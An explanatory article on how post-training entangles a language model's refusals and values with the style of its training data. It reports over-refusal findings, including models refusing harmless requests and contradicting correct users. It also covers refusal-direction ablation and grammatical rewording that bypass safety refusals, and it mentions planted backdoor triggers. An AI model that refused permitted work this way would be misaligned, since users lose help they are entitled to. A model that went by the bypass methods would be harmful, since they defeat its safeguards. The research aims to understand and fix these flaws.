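# How a language model's values can become tied to the style of its training data

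## How post-training gives a language model its values

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude started out as such predictors. Their developers then trained them further to answer questions, turn down some requests and keep a fairly steady character. A model's values are its stable tendencies in what it refuses, approves, condemns or aims at. Researchers infer these values from the model's behaviour, and this definition leaves open whether the model feels anything.

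Developers teach values mostly through examples. Each example has a tone, language, layout and subject area as well as a meaning, and a model can learn to act on those incidental features too. Its values then shift when only the style of the input changes.

### From text predictor to assistant

The first and longest stage is pretraining. The developer gathers a very large body of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At each position in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any kind of writing, but this "base model" is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions,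 because in some of its training text, such as exam papers, one question follows another.

Post-training turns a model of raw text into an assistant by training it to imitate examples and by rewarding it. It is short compared with the training that precedes it. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and intermediate versions from every stage of a family of open models built at the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on a further 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering. Producing the larger base model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. Post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs of each stage with different settings. The boundary between the two is a little blurred because the team deliberately included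 some instructions and worked reasoning in the later base-model data.

Commercial developers disclose much less. The training summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes post-training in one sentence, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found that the summary for the model's successor was not meaningfully different.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which means training the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a good response, and the model learns to predict the response token by token, given the prompt. As in pretraining, training reduces the sum of −log p, here over the tokens of the target response, where p is the probability the model gave to each one. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the aim as teaching a model to follow instructions and to respond in "the desired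 format and style", so the model is taught style from the start of post-training.

The next stage is preference training, which needs a judgement about which of two answers is better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank answers and a separate "reward model" learns to give answers scores that predict those rankings. An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, the limitations of early work on these methods included the narrow group of people supplying the judgements and the use of data almost entirely in English.

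A newer method, direct preference optimization, does without the reward model. It works on triplets of a prompt q, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and reduces this quantity:

```
loss = −log σ( β · [ log( p(y⁺|q) / p₀(y⁺|q) ) − log( p(y⁻|q) / p₀(y⁻|q) ) ] )
```

Here p is the probability the model now gives to a whole response, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how far the model can move from its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

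In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One common algorithm samples a group of answers to the same question and rates each against the rest. For mathematics or code, the score can come from a fixed rule, such as whether the final number is right. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines this variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as replacing the learned reward model with such a rule. No such rule exists for whether a refusal was warranted or a reply was kind, so those scores have to come from people or from another model.

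According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the smaller Olmo 3 assistant was trained on roughly 2.2 million supervised examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts.

### Content and form in one training example

A supervised training set might include a prompt that commands the model, in one curt English sentence, to write a letter that will scare an elderly neighbour into selling her house. The target response opens with an apology, declines in two plain sentences to help intimidate anyone, and offers to draft a fair purchase offer instead.

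The content of the training example is what the user wants, the harm it would do, and the fact that declining is right. The form is everything else, including the curtness, the grammar of a command, the English, the lack of layout, the subject of letters and houses, and the apologetic opening of the reply. A human reader knows at once that the intimidation is the reason for the refusal, but nothing in the example marks it as the reason. Training rewards the model for predicting "I'm sorry" and the words after it, and the model can use any feature of the prompt that helps with the prediction. The example therefore fits the rule "refuse to help frighten people", but it also fits "refuse curt commands" and "refuse letters about property".

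Pretraining may well tilt the model towards the sensible reading, since the base model has already learned a lot about how people talk about threats. Other training examples also help, such as a curt command for a cake recipe followed by the recipe, which is evidence against the rule about curtness. But the training set will only contain such examples if someone thought to include them.

Preference data has the same gap. Suppose the rejected response in a pair provides the threatening letter in a cheerful tone with bold headings, while the preferred one declines in sober prose. The two differ in tone and layout as well as in what they do, but the data records only which one was preferred. The formula above treats y⁺ and y⁻ as whole responses, and in reinforcement learning the score is typically one number for the whole answer.

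Developers cannot fix this by making training ignore style, because style is often something they want to teach. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists style alongside helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as something preference training is meant to improve.

### Teaching refusals and character

Models learn to refuse through the same methods: supervised examples in which the target response declines, pairs in which the declining answer wins, and scored practice on harmful requests. The difficult part is learning when to refuse. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model cannot both refuse a request and fulfil it, so it has to learn when to do each from many separately built datasets, each with its own purpose.

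Language models refuse requests for reasons other than danger. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also classify as refusals a model's replies when a request is too vague to answer, needs abilities the model lacks, treats the model as a human being with a body, or calls for a qualified professional. They note that refusals usually have a characteristic tone and stance.

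Post-training can also aim more broadly at a model's persona, the character it presents, including its manner, tastes and values. Anthropic has published the document it uses to shape Claude's persona, *Claude's Constitution*. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer cultivated judgement to strict rules, partly because of how training generalises. They fear that if Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that doesn't help the person, it might come to treat protecting itself as more important than the person's needs. They also hold that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe, so Claude should not refuse simply because it is in doubt.

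A document affects a model only once it becomes training data. When Anthropic announced the constitution, it explained that Claude itself uses the text to generate this data: material that teaches the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses. Claude therefore also determines the form of these conversations.

Training a model on one kind of text can change how it behaves in a very different setting, even when the text doesn't demonstrate that behaviour. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science blog that training on a small set of chats in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour to zero in tests where the model faced such dilemmas itself while using software tools. Training on machine-written documents about the constitution, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, also improved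 behaviour, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Developers and their business customers can also steer a finished model without further training by using a system prompt, a text the model receives before the user's first message. According to Lawfare, system prompts generally set out a model's tone and its intended and unintended purposes. A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it influences the model only while it is part of the input.

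### Scoring safety

The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The rate depends on how many tries each request gets. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) puts each of 100 harmful requests to a model ten times and counts a success if any of the ten answers is harmful. If each try worked 10% of the time and the tries were independent, at least one of ten would work about 65% of the time. Rates are therefore usually comparable within a study, but often not between studies.

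A model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Good test sets for over-refusal contain harmless requests that sound dangerous. Klerings and colleagues used a set of 100, on subjects close to those of the harmful requests.

Anthropic's September 2026 card reports tests of Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful and harmless requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app, it gave a harmless response to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones. A safety score therefore applies to a model combined with its system prompt, and a study that leaves the prompt out may measure behavior that ordinary users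 never encounter.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". That method would count an answer that apologises and then helps as a refusal. They therefore added a model judge, a second language model that classifies each answer as safe or unsafe. Murray and colleagues used a judge that scores each answer from 0 to 100 against a written description of the fault, which should be unmistakable in answers that score above 70.

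Judges make mistakes, and those mistakes can be biased in one direction. Klerings and colleagues compared their judge, a model called WildGuard, with human labels on 120 answers and found 91.7% agreement. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard labelled an answer a refusal and the human labelled it compliance, so their attack success rates are, if anything, slightly low. Some answers are hard even for people to classify. Anthropic found that its model sometimes declined the explicit request but then gave related practical detail, which its deliberately strict grading often counted as a failure. A judge model has also been post-trained, so its accuracy may depend on style. When a study varies the style of its test requests, checking the judge against human labels in each style is more informative than a single overall figure.

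### Activations, directions and the refusal direction

Because behaviour alone cannot show why a model refused a request, researchers also look at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In a large model, each token has a list of thousands of these numbers, and each layer takes the list as input and adds to the numbers in it. The list is a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the numbers, which a token's vector can match strongly or not at all. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts, such as a text's language or sentiment, as directions.

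Arditi and colleagues looked for one that governs refusal. They averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions, averaged them again over harmless ones, and subtracted:

```
r = (mean activation, harmful) − (mean activation, harmless)
```

They then changed the model's activations while it was running. Adding a direction to the activations is called steering, written x′ = x + αr, where α sets the strength. When they added r, models refused harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. When they erased the component along r, models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. These results held in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. The direction r is called the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activity whose strength largely determines whether it refuses.

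Erasing the direction does not completely stop a model from refusing, and the effect can depend on the system prompt. With the direction erased, Llama-2 7B had an attack success rate of 79.9% on a standard test without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default system prompt. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference (74.8% without it, 79.2% with it).

The interventions show that r controls refusal, but they don't show what normally activates r, and it would be a mistake to read r as the model's idea of harm. Because r is a difference between averages, it contains every average difference between the harmful and harmless instructions, which came from different collections. *Minionese* (2026) reviews later work that distinguishes harmfulness from refusal. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found a separate direction for each, and found that a model could still represent a request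 as harmful after an attack had suppressed the refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found in the same year that whole families of directions can control refusal.

Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 groups of refusals. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. Erasing the safety-related direction nearly ended refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the groups unrelated to safety. So refusal seems to have several components, even though it behaves like a single control under steering.

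To see the components, researchers use a sparse autoencoder. Raw activations are hard to read because many concepts overlap in the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of only a few of them:

```
x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ   (nearly all z equal to 0)
```

Each dictionary entry, or latent, ideally stands for one recognisable concept. Researchers identify the concept by looking at the texts that activate the latent, and often have a language model write the label. Some latents have no clear meaning, and a label is only a guess until someone steers the model with the latent and observes what it does. Using this approach, Joad and colleagues found a core of latents shared by many kinds of refusal, and a long tail of others specific to a particular subject area or way of refusing.

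## What it means for a value to depend on a style

If only harm activates a model's refusal direction, the model should refuse a harmful request however the user words it. If a curt tone or the grammar of a command also helps activate it, rewording the request can change whether the model refuses.

A value is entangled with a cue when it depends on a feature of the input, such as tone, grammar, language, format or subject area, that merely accompanied the value in training and does not bear on whether the behaviour is right. To establish entanglement, a researcher has to show that:

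1. the model behaves differently across matched pairs, meaning two inputs with the same content and different style;
2. the content of each pair really is the same;
3. the difference comes from what occurred together in training.

### Measuring the effect of style

Let c be the content of a request, and let s₀ and s₁ be two styles, say a question and a command. The effect of style on refusal is the average change in the probability of refusing when the style changes and the content does not:

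```
Δ = average over c of [ P(refuse | c, s₁) − P(refuse | c, s₀) ]
```

If a model refuses 60% of a set of requests when they are phrased as questions and 90% when they are phrased as commands, Δ is 0.30. The formula also works for other responses, such as calling an action wrong.

Statisticians call this quantity an average treatment effect. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses it to find out what reward models reward, and explains why sorting existing texts by style and comparing their average scores is not enough. If the gloomy texts in a collection also have more typos, the comparison measures the effect of typos as well as gloom. Similarly, if users who swear also tend to make more harmful requests, a raw comparison would link swearing to refusal even in a model that ignored swearing.

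Δ can be zero even when style matters a great deal, because politeness might raise refusals on one subject and lower them on another. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) set a stricter standard, which requires the output to stay the same for practically every input when the irrelevant feature changes. A chat model that samples its answers will rarely meet this standard exactly, but the spread of the differences across inputs is worth reporting alongside their average. Δ is also zero for a model that refuses everything. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) therefore also describes sensitivity tests, which make the smallest edit to the content that should change the correct answer.

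### Keeping the content the same

Researchers usually make matched pairs by asking a language model to rewrite each text, but the model tends to change more than they asked for. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever it was asked to change. They therefore rewrite each text into the other style, rewrite the result back, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites then contain the model's unrequested changes, so the effects of those changes cancel out on average.

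This method provably works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. Refusal tests could easily violate the first assumption. A rewriter that makes a blunt request polite may also soften the harm in it, and may not restore that harm when it makes the request blunt again.

Sometimes style and content can't be fully separated even in principle. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic product reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed review, which is therefore more helpful. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, concede that syntax is hard to separate completely from meaning, so they study only fixed sequences of parts of speech. For refusals, a practical check is to have people read both versions of a request and judge whether the same answer would serve both.

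### Tracing the difference to training

The most direct evidence comes from changing the training data and retraining the model. Murray and colleagues did this with Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. About 250 of the training examples reject questions that contain false attributions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When they retrained it with fewer of these examples, or added examples that accept true attributions, it denied true attributions less often and still rejected over 90% of the false ones.

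Shaib and colleagues created the coincidence themselves by fine-tuning OLMo 2 models on about 21,600 statements of fact in which each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. The assistant model with 7 billion weights scored 0.92 when a fact appeared in its usual pattern and 0.51 when it appeared in a pattern from a different subject area. The model still scored 0.90 when key words were replaced with their antonyms, which ruined the meaning but kept the usual pattern. The experiment shows that co-occurrence in training can produce a dependence on style. It can't show that co-occurrence caused a particular quirk in a commercial model, and when the training data is secret, that cause can usually only be inferred.

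### A toy case

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 harmful requests, 950 phrased as commands and 50 as questions, each followed by a refusal. The set also contains many harmless commands with helpful answers, so the rule "refuse all commands" fits badly. The rule "refuse harmful requests" fits all 1,000 refusals, and "refuse harmful commands" fits all but the 50 questions.

A model doesn't have to choose between these two rules, because it can also learn a mixture. Let h be 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise, let c now be 1 for a command and 0 for a question, and suppose the model has learned this:

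```
P(refuse) = σ(8h + 3c − 7)
```

| Request | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Harmful command | 98.2% |
| Harmful question | 73.1% |
| Harmless command | 1.8% |
| Harmless question | 0.1% |

Harm has the largest effect in this rule, but for harmful requests Δ is still 0.25. If we count each refusal as a single outcome with loss −log p, the average loss over the 1,000 refusals is 0.033. It would fall to 0.018 if the model refused the questions as reliably as the commands. Training therefore pushes the model to close the gap, but the extra push comes from only the 50 refusals that answer questions. The model could also close the gap by learning something else those 50 questions share, such as their subject, and it would then still fail on questions about other subjects.

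An ordinary test, which uses new requests from the same source, would miss the problem. On 100 harmful requests of that kind, the mixed rule would produce about 97 refusals and a rule based on harm alone about 98. On 100 harmful questions, the mixed rule would produce about 73 refusals and the rule based on harm alone would still produce about 98.

### Shortcut learning

This pattern is an example of what *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls a shortcut, a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement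 but did no better than guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned position instead of shape.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested groups. Only some possible rules fit the training data, only some of those work on new data of the same kind, and only some of those work on data of a different kind. Nothing in the training data distinguishes a shortcut from the intended rule. The rule that a network learns depends on its architecture, the data, the loss and the optimisation method. For example, the usual classification loss tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple feature that predicts well.

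Shortcuts are harder to identify in cases of entanglement because people may disagree about which requests deserve a refusal, whereas everyone agrees on which pictures show stars. Murray and colleagues note that post-training data shows that a behaviour should occur, but rarely specifies all the conditions under which it should. A developer may therefore have no settled rule to judge the model's rule against.

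### Does pretraining prevent mixed rules?

The general argument for expecting entanglement runs as follows.

Premise 1: In post-training data, form and value occur together.

Premise 2: Several rules therefore fit the data about equally well.

Premise 3: Training may settle on a rule that mixes form with meaning.

Conclusion: The value may then shift when only the form changes.

The co-occurrence is easy to document. Klerings and colleagues found that between 59% and 87% of English user prompts in three open post-training collections ended in a command, depending on the collection and the stage of training. These figures cover all prompts, not just harmful ones, but they show how heavily prompts can favor one form. The toy case shows how several rules can then fit the same data. Most of the disagreement is about the premise about mixed rules.

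The main objection is that a base model has already learned a concept of harm in pretraining, so attaching refusal to that concept may be the easiest change for post-training to make.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested a simpler version of this idea. They fine-tuned RoBERTa language models to sort sentences into two classes, using examples that fit both a surface rule, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and a grammatical rule, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules conflict. Models pretrained on up to a billion words could represent most of the grammatical features but mostly followed the surface rule. Only the model pretrained on about 30 billion words leaned towards the grammatical rule with some regularity. The models therefore needed far more pretraining to favour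 grammatical features than to represent them.

The results from Warstadt and colleagues also support the objection, because a few counterexamples were enough to change which rule a model learned. In one task, the RoBERTa model with the most pretraining switched to the grammatical rule when only 0.1% of its training examples contradicted the surface rule, while models with less pretraining needed 1%. In the toy case, 5% of the refusals are counterexamples, and current models have more than a hundred times as much pretraining as that RoBERTa. This suggests that the toy model might well learn to refuse only harmful requests, and that the greater danger would be in styles that hardly ever appear among the refusals. However, harm is a much harder concept than a verb ending, and Warstadt and colleagues expect preferences for higher-level features to need more data.

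Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, looked at the question inside a modern model, the smaller Olmo 3. He extracted a small set of directions that separate moral from neutral texts and followed them through training. By the end of pretraining, these directions had almost reached their final pretraining form (a cosine similarity of 0.999), and post-training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had only a weak forerunner in the base model (a cosine similarity of 0.155 to the final direction). So the model's moral concepts came from pretraining, while post-training built the refusal mechanism largely from scratch.

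He then swapped parts of the activations between matched requests to see what influenced refusal. About three-quarters of the influence lay outside the moral directions, and a single direction for harm could account for roughly all of the part inside them. This weakens the idea that refusal automatically draws on everything a model has learned about right and wrong. The experiment did not identify what lay outside the moral directions, so it is not evidence that style influences refusal. The swapping test covered only 42 pairs of requests in one model, and a less detailed test on a Llama model suggested that its refusals draw on moral content more broadly.

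Some of the evidence that models have a concept of harm is open to doubt. It often comes from probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that such probes scored above 98% on data like their training data, but detected only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections. The team also replaced the harmful words in requests but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When the team paraphrased some of them, the probes' accuracy rose to 83% to 100%.

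Those probes were trained on data in which form and harm were correlated, so they may have learned a shortcut even if the model has a concept of harm that doesn't depend on form. Klerings and colleagues reduced this correlation by using closely matched harmless requests. Their probe, trained only on commands, was about 70% accurate on commands and on seven other grammatical forms. Information about harm seems to remain when a request is reworded, though 70% is modest when guessing would give 50%.

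Behaviour is better evidence of whether refusal uses that information alone. Klerings and colleagues describe refusal as a soft AND-gate that responds to harm and command form together. Varying the grammar of the safety examples in training cut the attack success rate for conditional requests from 85% to 8%. Pretraining evidently did not prevent that model from learning a rule that mixes harm with grammatical form. How often pretraining prevents such mixed rules in other models probably depends on the cue and on how many counterexamples the training data contains.

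### Other reasons why behaviour changes with style

A model may answer a harmful request because it doesn't understand the request, as can happen in languages it handles poorly. In that case, the cause is too little training in the language rather than a misleading coincidence in the training data. Researchers can check for this by asking the model to explain the request or to do harmless tasks in the same style. If it explains the harm accurately and still answers, poor comprehension is an unlikely cause.

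A model's decisions can also differ by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how varied the sampled answers are. The safety decision changed at least once for 32% of the prompts, although their wording stayed the same. Even a model that refused every request 90% of the time, whatever the style, would give different decisions on 18% of matched pairs if a researcher sampled one answer to each version. Sampling each version many times distinguishes this noise from a consistent tendency to refuse one style more often.

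Models may also be erratically sensitive to wording, with no style consistently favouring one response. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of small, irrelevant changes to prompts in 50 open models and found that supervised fine-tuning tended to reduce these effects. Entanglement should behave differently, since fine-tuning on lopsided examples creates it. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can therefore help to distinguish the two.

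The scoring method can also create an apparent effect. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that rigid scoring accounted for much of the models' reported sensitivity to prompt wording, because it marked correct answers wrong when they used unexpected words. Model judges avoid some of that rigidity, but they disagree. In *The Instability of Safety*, the share of prompts on which Llama's decisions varied fell from 32% to 27.3% when a different model judged the responses. A judge that mistakes a warm tone for compliance would produce a nonzero Δ even if the model's decisions never changed.

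A deliberately planted trigger, or backdoor, is harder to separate from entanglement. An attacker might add training examples in which a rare phrase always comes before a harmful answer. The model then depends on a cue that accompanied the behaviour in training, as in entanglement, and perhaps through the same mechanism. The difference is that the attacker chose the cue to control the model, whereas an entangled cue got into the data unintentionally, and behavioural tests alone can't show which of these happened.

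### When style is evidence

Some stylistic features affect which response is right. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of feature by how changing them would affect the correct label. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. In a film review, the director's name scores low on both, so a model judging whether the review is favourable should ignore it. The word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, so even an ideal reader has to use it together with the words around it.

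Putting a question in the past tense can change its meaning, just as adding "not" can. "How did smugglers hide gold in the 1930s?" sounds like a history question, while the same question in the present tense may sound like a request for help. A model that answers the historical version more freely could be reading the user's purpose correctly. That reading justifies a historical account, but it doesn't justify giving methods that would work today, because they would be just as useful to a smuggler whichever tense the question used.

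Swearing may be a sign that a user is angry or that the conversation is informal, and a model can reasonably reply in a more relaxed tone. But swearing has no bearing on whether the model should deceive that user. Because the same cue can be good evidence for one behaviour and incidental to another, researchers have to ask whether it is incidental to the value they are testing.

Correlations in the training data can't show whether a feature of style should affect a model's response. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines reviewers who like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" go with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the praise intact, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Conversely, "not" could appear equally often in praise and in complaints, but adding it to a sentence would still reverse the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that nobody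 can meaningfully define a spurious feature without knowledge of the task. For values, that knowledge includes moral judgement. Two people who disagree about whether rudeness is a reason for suspicion will also disagree about whether a model's values are entangled with style if it refuses rude requests more often. A study is easier to assess if the researchers state the right response to each version of a request, and why it is right, before they test the model.

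Misclassifying a cue can lead a developer to damage a model. Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representations significantly hurt its performance. A developer who trained an assistant to ignore tense altogether would probably make it worse at answering real history questions.

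## How accidental patterns enter post-training data

Developers usually build a post-training set by combining collections from different sources, such as mathematics problems, coding tasks and a commissioned set of refusals. Each collection has its own phrasing and layout. Murray and colleagues call the outcome "chunky post-training", in which the model learns the intended behaviour from each chunk of data and also learns to associate that behaviour with the chunk's style.

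The supervised training set for Tülu 3 combines about 940,000 examples from several collections. About 11,000 come from CoCoNot, which teaches the model to push back when a user's premise is wrong. About 64,000 are mathematics problems from NuminaMath, and 220 teach the model who made it. The people who wrote CoCoNot's examples probably saw little need to include questions with true premises, since the other collections contain plenty. But the questions in those collections are phrased differently, so phrasing alone predicts fairly well whether the model should contradict the user. Developers may never audit the whole mixture, so they can also miss other imbalances, such as the predominance of commands.

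Murray and colleagues found odd behaviour of this kind in commercial models from late 2025. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. When a message described a parent accidentally locking their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes treated it as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey. A developer might want to teach a model to contradict users and solve riddles, but these models did so where it wasn't appropriate.

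### Searching for failures with SURF

To find such failures systematically, Murray and colleagues built SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures). It only needs to send prompts and read answers, so it works on commercial models. The researcher supplies a rubric, which is a written description of one kind of failure, and a list of prompt attributes such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues had a language model extract their attributes from Tülu 3's training prompts. SURF then repeats four steps:

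1. It draws up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. A typical round produces 360 prompts.
2. The model under test answers each prompt.
3. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric, with a preference for surprising failures on realistic prompts.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far. It gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that contain it, and the next round draws attributes in proportion to these weights.

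Suppose two kept prompts, with scores of 91 and 73, demand a yes-or-no answer, and a third, with a score of 60, mentions chemistry. The weights are 164 for yes-or-no questions and 60 for chemistry, so the next round will favour yes-or-no questions by nearly three to one. The search usually settles within 5 to 15 rounds, and different runs settle on different kinds of prompt. Murray and colleagues therefore ran about 15 searches in parallel and pooled the best results. The table shows how many of the final 75 outputs violated each rubric.

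| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Contradicting a correct user | Ignoring needs such as distress | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
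| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

These percentages describe the worst 75 outputs from a search that typically tries tens of thousands of prompts and is designed to find failures, so they don't measure how often a model fails in everyday use. Haiku's 100% means that all 75 outputs were refusals of harmless requests, but such requests could still be very rare among real users. A score of 0% doesn't prove that a failure never happens. GPT-5.1 scored 0% for unneeded code, yet Murray and colleagues also show it responding with Python to a plain list of things to do in different weather. Tülu 3's high scores may partly reflect the choice of attributes, which came from its own training prompts.

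The failures were not sampling flukes. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each 20 times without changing its substance, and sampled 100 answers to every version. Except in mathematics, failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered them only slightly.

But we may still not know what triggers a failure that persists when the prompt is reworded. Haiku said the sum was wrong in all 20 tries when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and in none of 20 when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Murray and colleagues tried dozens of such variants and saw no clear pattern in syntax or formatting. SURF can therefore show that a model misbehaves on certain prompts without showing which feature of them is responsible.

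Most of these tests also left out the system prompt. When Murray and colleagues added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, the search found far fewer failures, though some remained.

### Tracing failures to their source with TURF

A second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), traces a failure back to the training examples that may have caused it. It needs access to the training data, so Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3.

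TURF first uses a language model to describe every training prompt with ten attributes and every training response with ten more. It then groups the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters of similar meaning, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same attribute. Given a bad answer, one judge model lists ten attributes of the answer without seeing the rubric, so that it can't just repeat the rubric. Another judge, which does see the rubric, picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data and counts how often each prompt cluster occurs with them. Among the attributes of the prompt that led to the bad answer, the one whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

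TURF doesn't adjust this count for how common a feature is in the whole training set, so a feature that many prompts share could rank first just because it is common. Its results are best treated as leads that need a separate check.

Tülu 3 wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal vocabulary, and TURF linked such vocabulary to 831 of the 1,000 closest matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in CodeAlpaca, a coding dataset. Tülu 3 may therefore respond with code when someone asks it to elucidate a point about language.

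Even a tiny part of the training data can affect a model's behavior. The 220 prompts about Tülu 3's identity make up about 0.02% of the training set, but the model sometimes claims that its creator, the Allen Institute for AI, also made other companies' models. Another fault was that the trained model refused many harmless questions about the iPhone 13. A simple keyword search traced this to several refusals in the training data to give technical details of that phone.

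The most thorough check involved LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. In NuminaMath, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in Tülu 3's other mathematics collections, and 65% of the responses use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these responses it invents the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used sympy 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because the invented results were often wrong.

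A similar test used 1,500 logical reasoning questions, laid out like the data-extraction examples in Tülu 3's training data, with headings such as "Context:". Those examples ask for very short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often shrinking to a single word, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2 7B, which had different post-training, barely changed, so the new layout probably didn't just make the questions harder.

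### Removing and balancing the data

Murray and colleagues reduced Tülu 3's false denials about inventions by retraining it with about 250 rebuttals removed or balanced. They also retrained the model without the rest of CoCoNot, and its general tendency to contradict users fell. So the effect of the 250 examples depends partly on other training data, and a developer who inspects each collection separately could miss it.

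Murray and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the experiment on a harmless habit. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". Over 100,000 training examples show the pattern, and 93% of the two-part problems have the phrase. When the researchers varied the number of examples with and without the phrase, the model's use of it varied too. When no example contained the phrase, the model never produced it, which rules out pretraining as the source.

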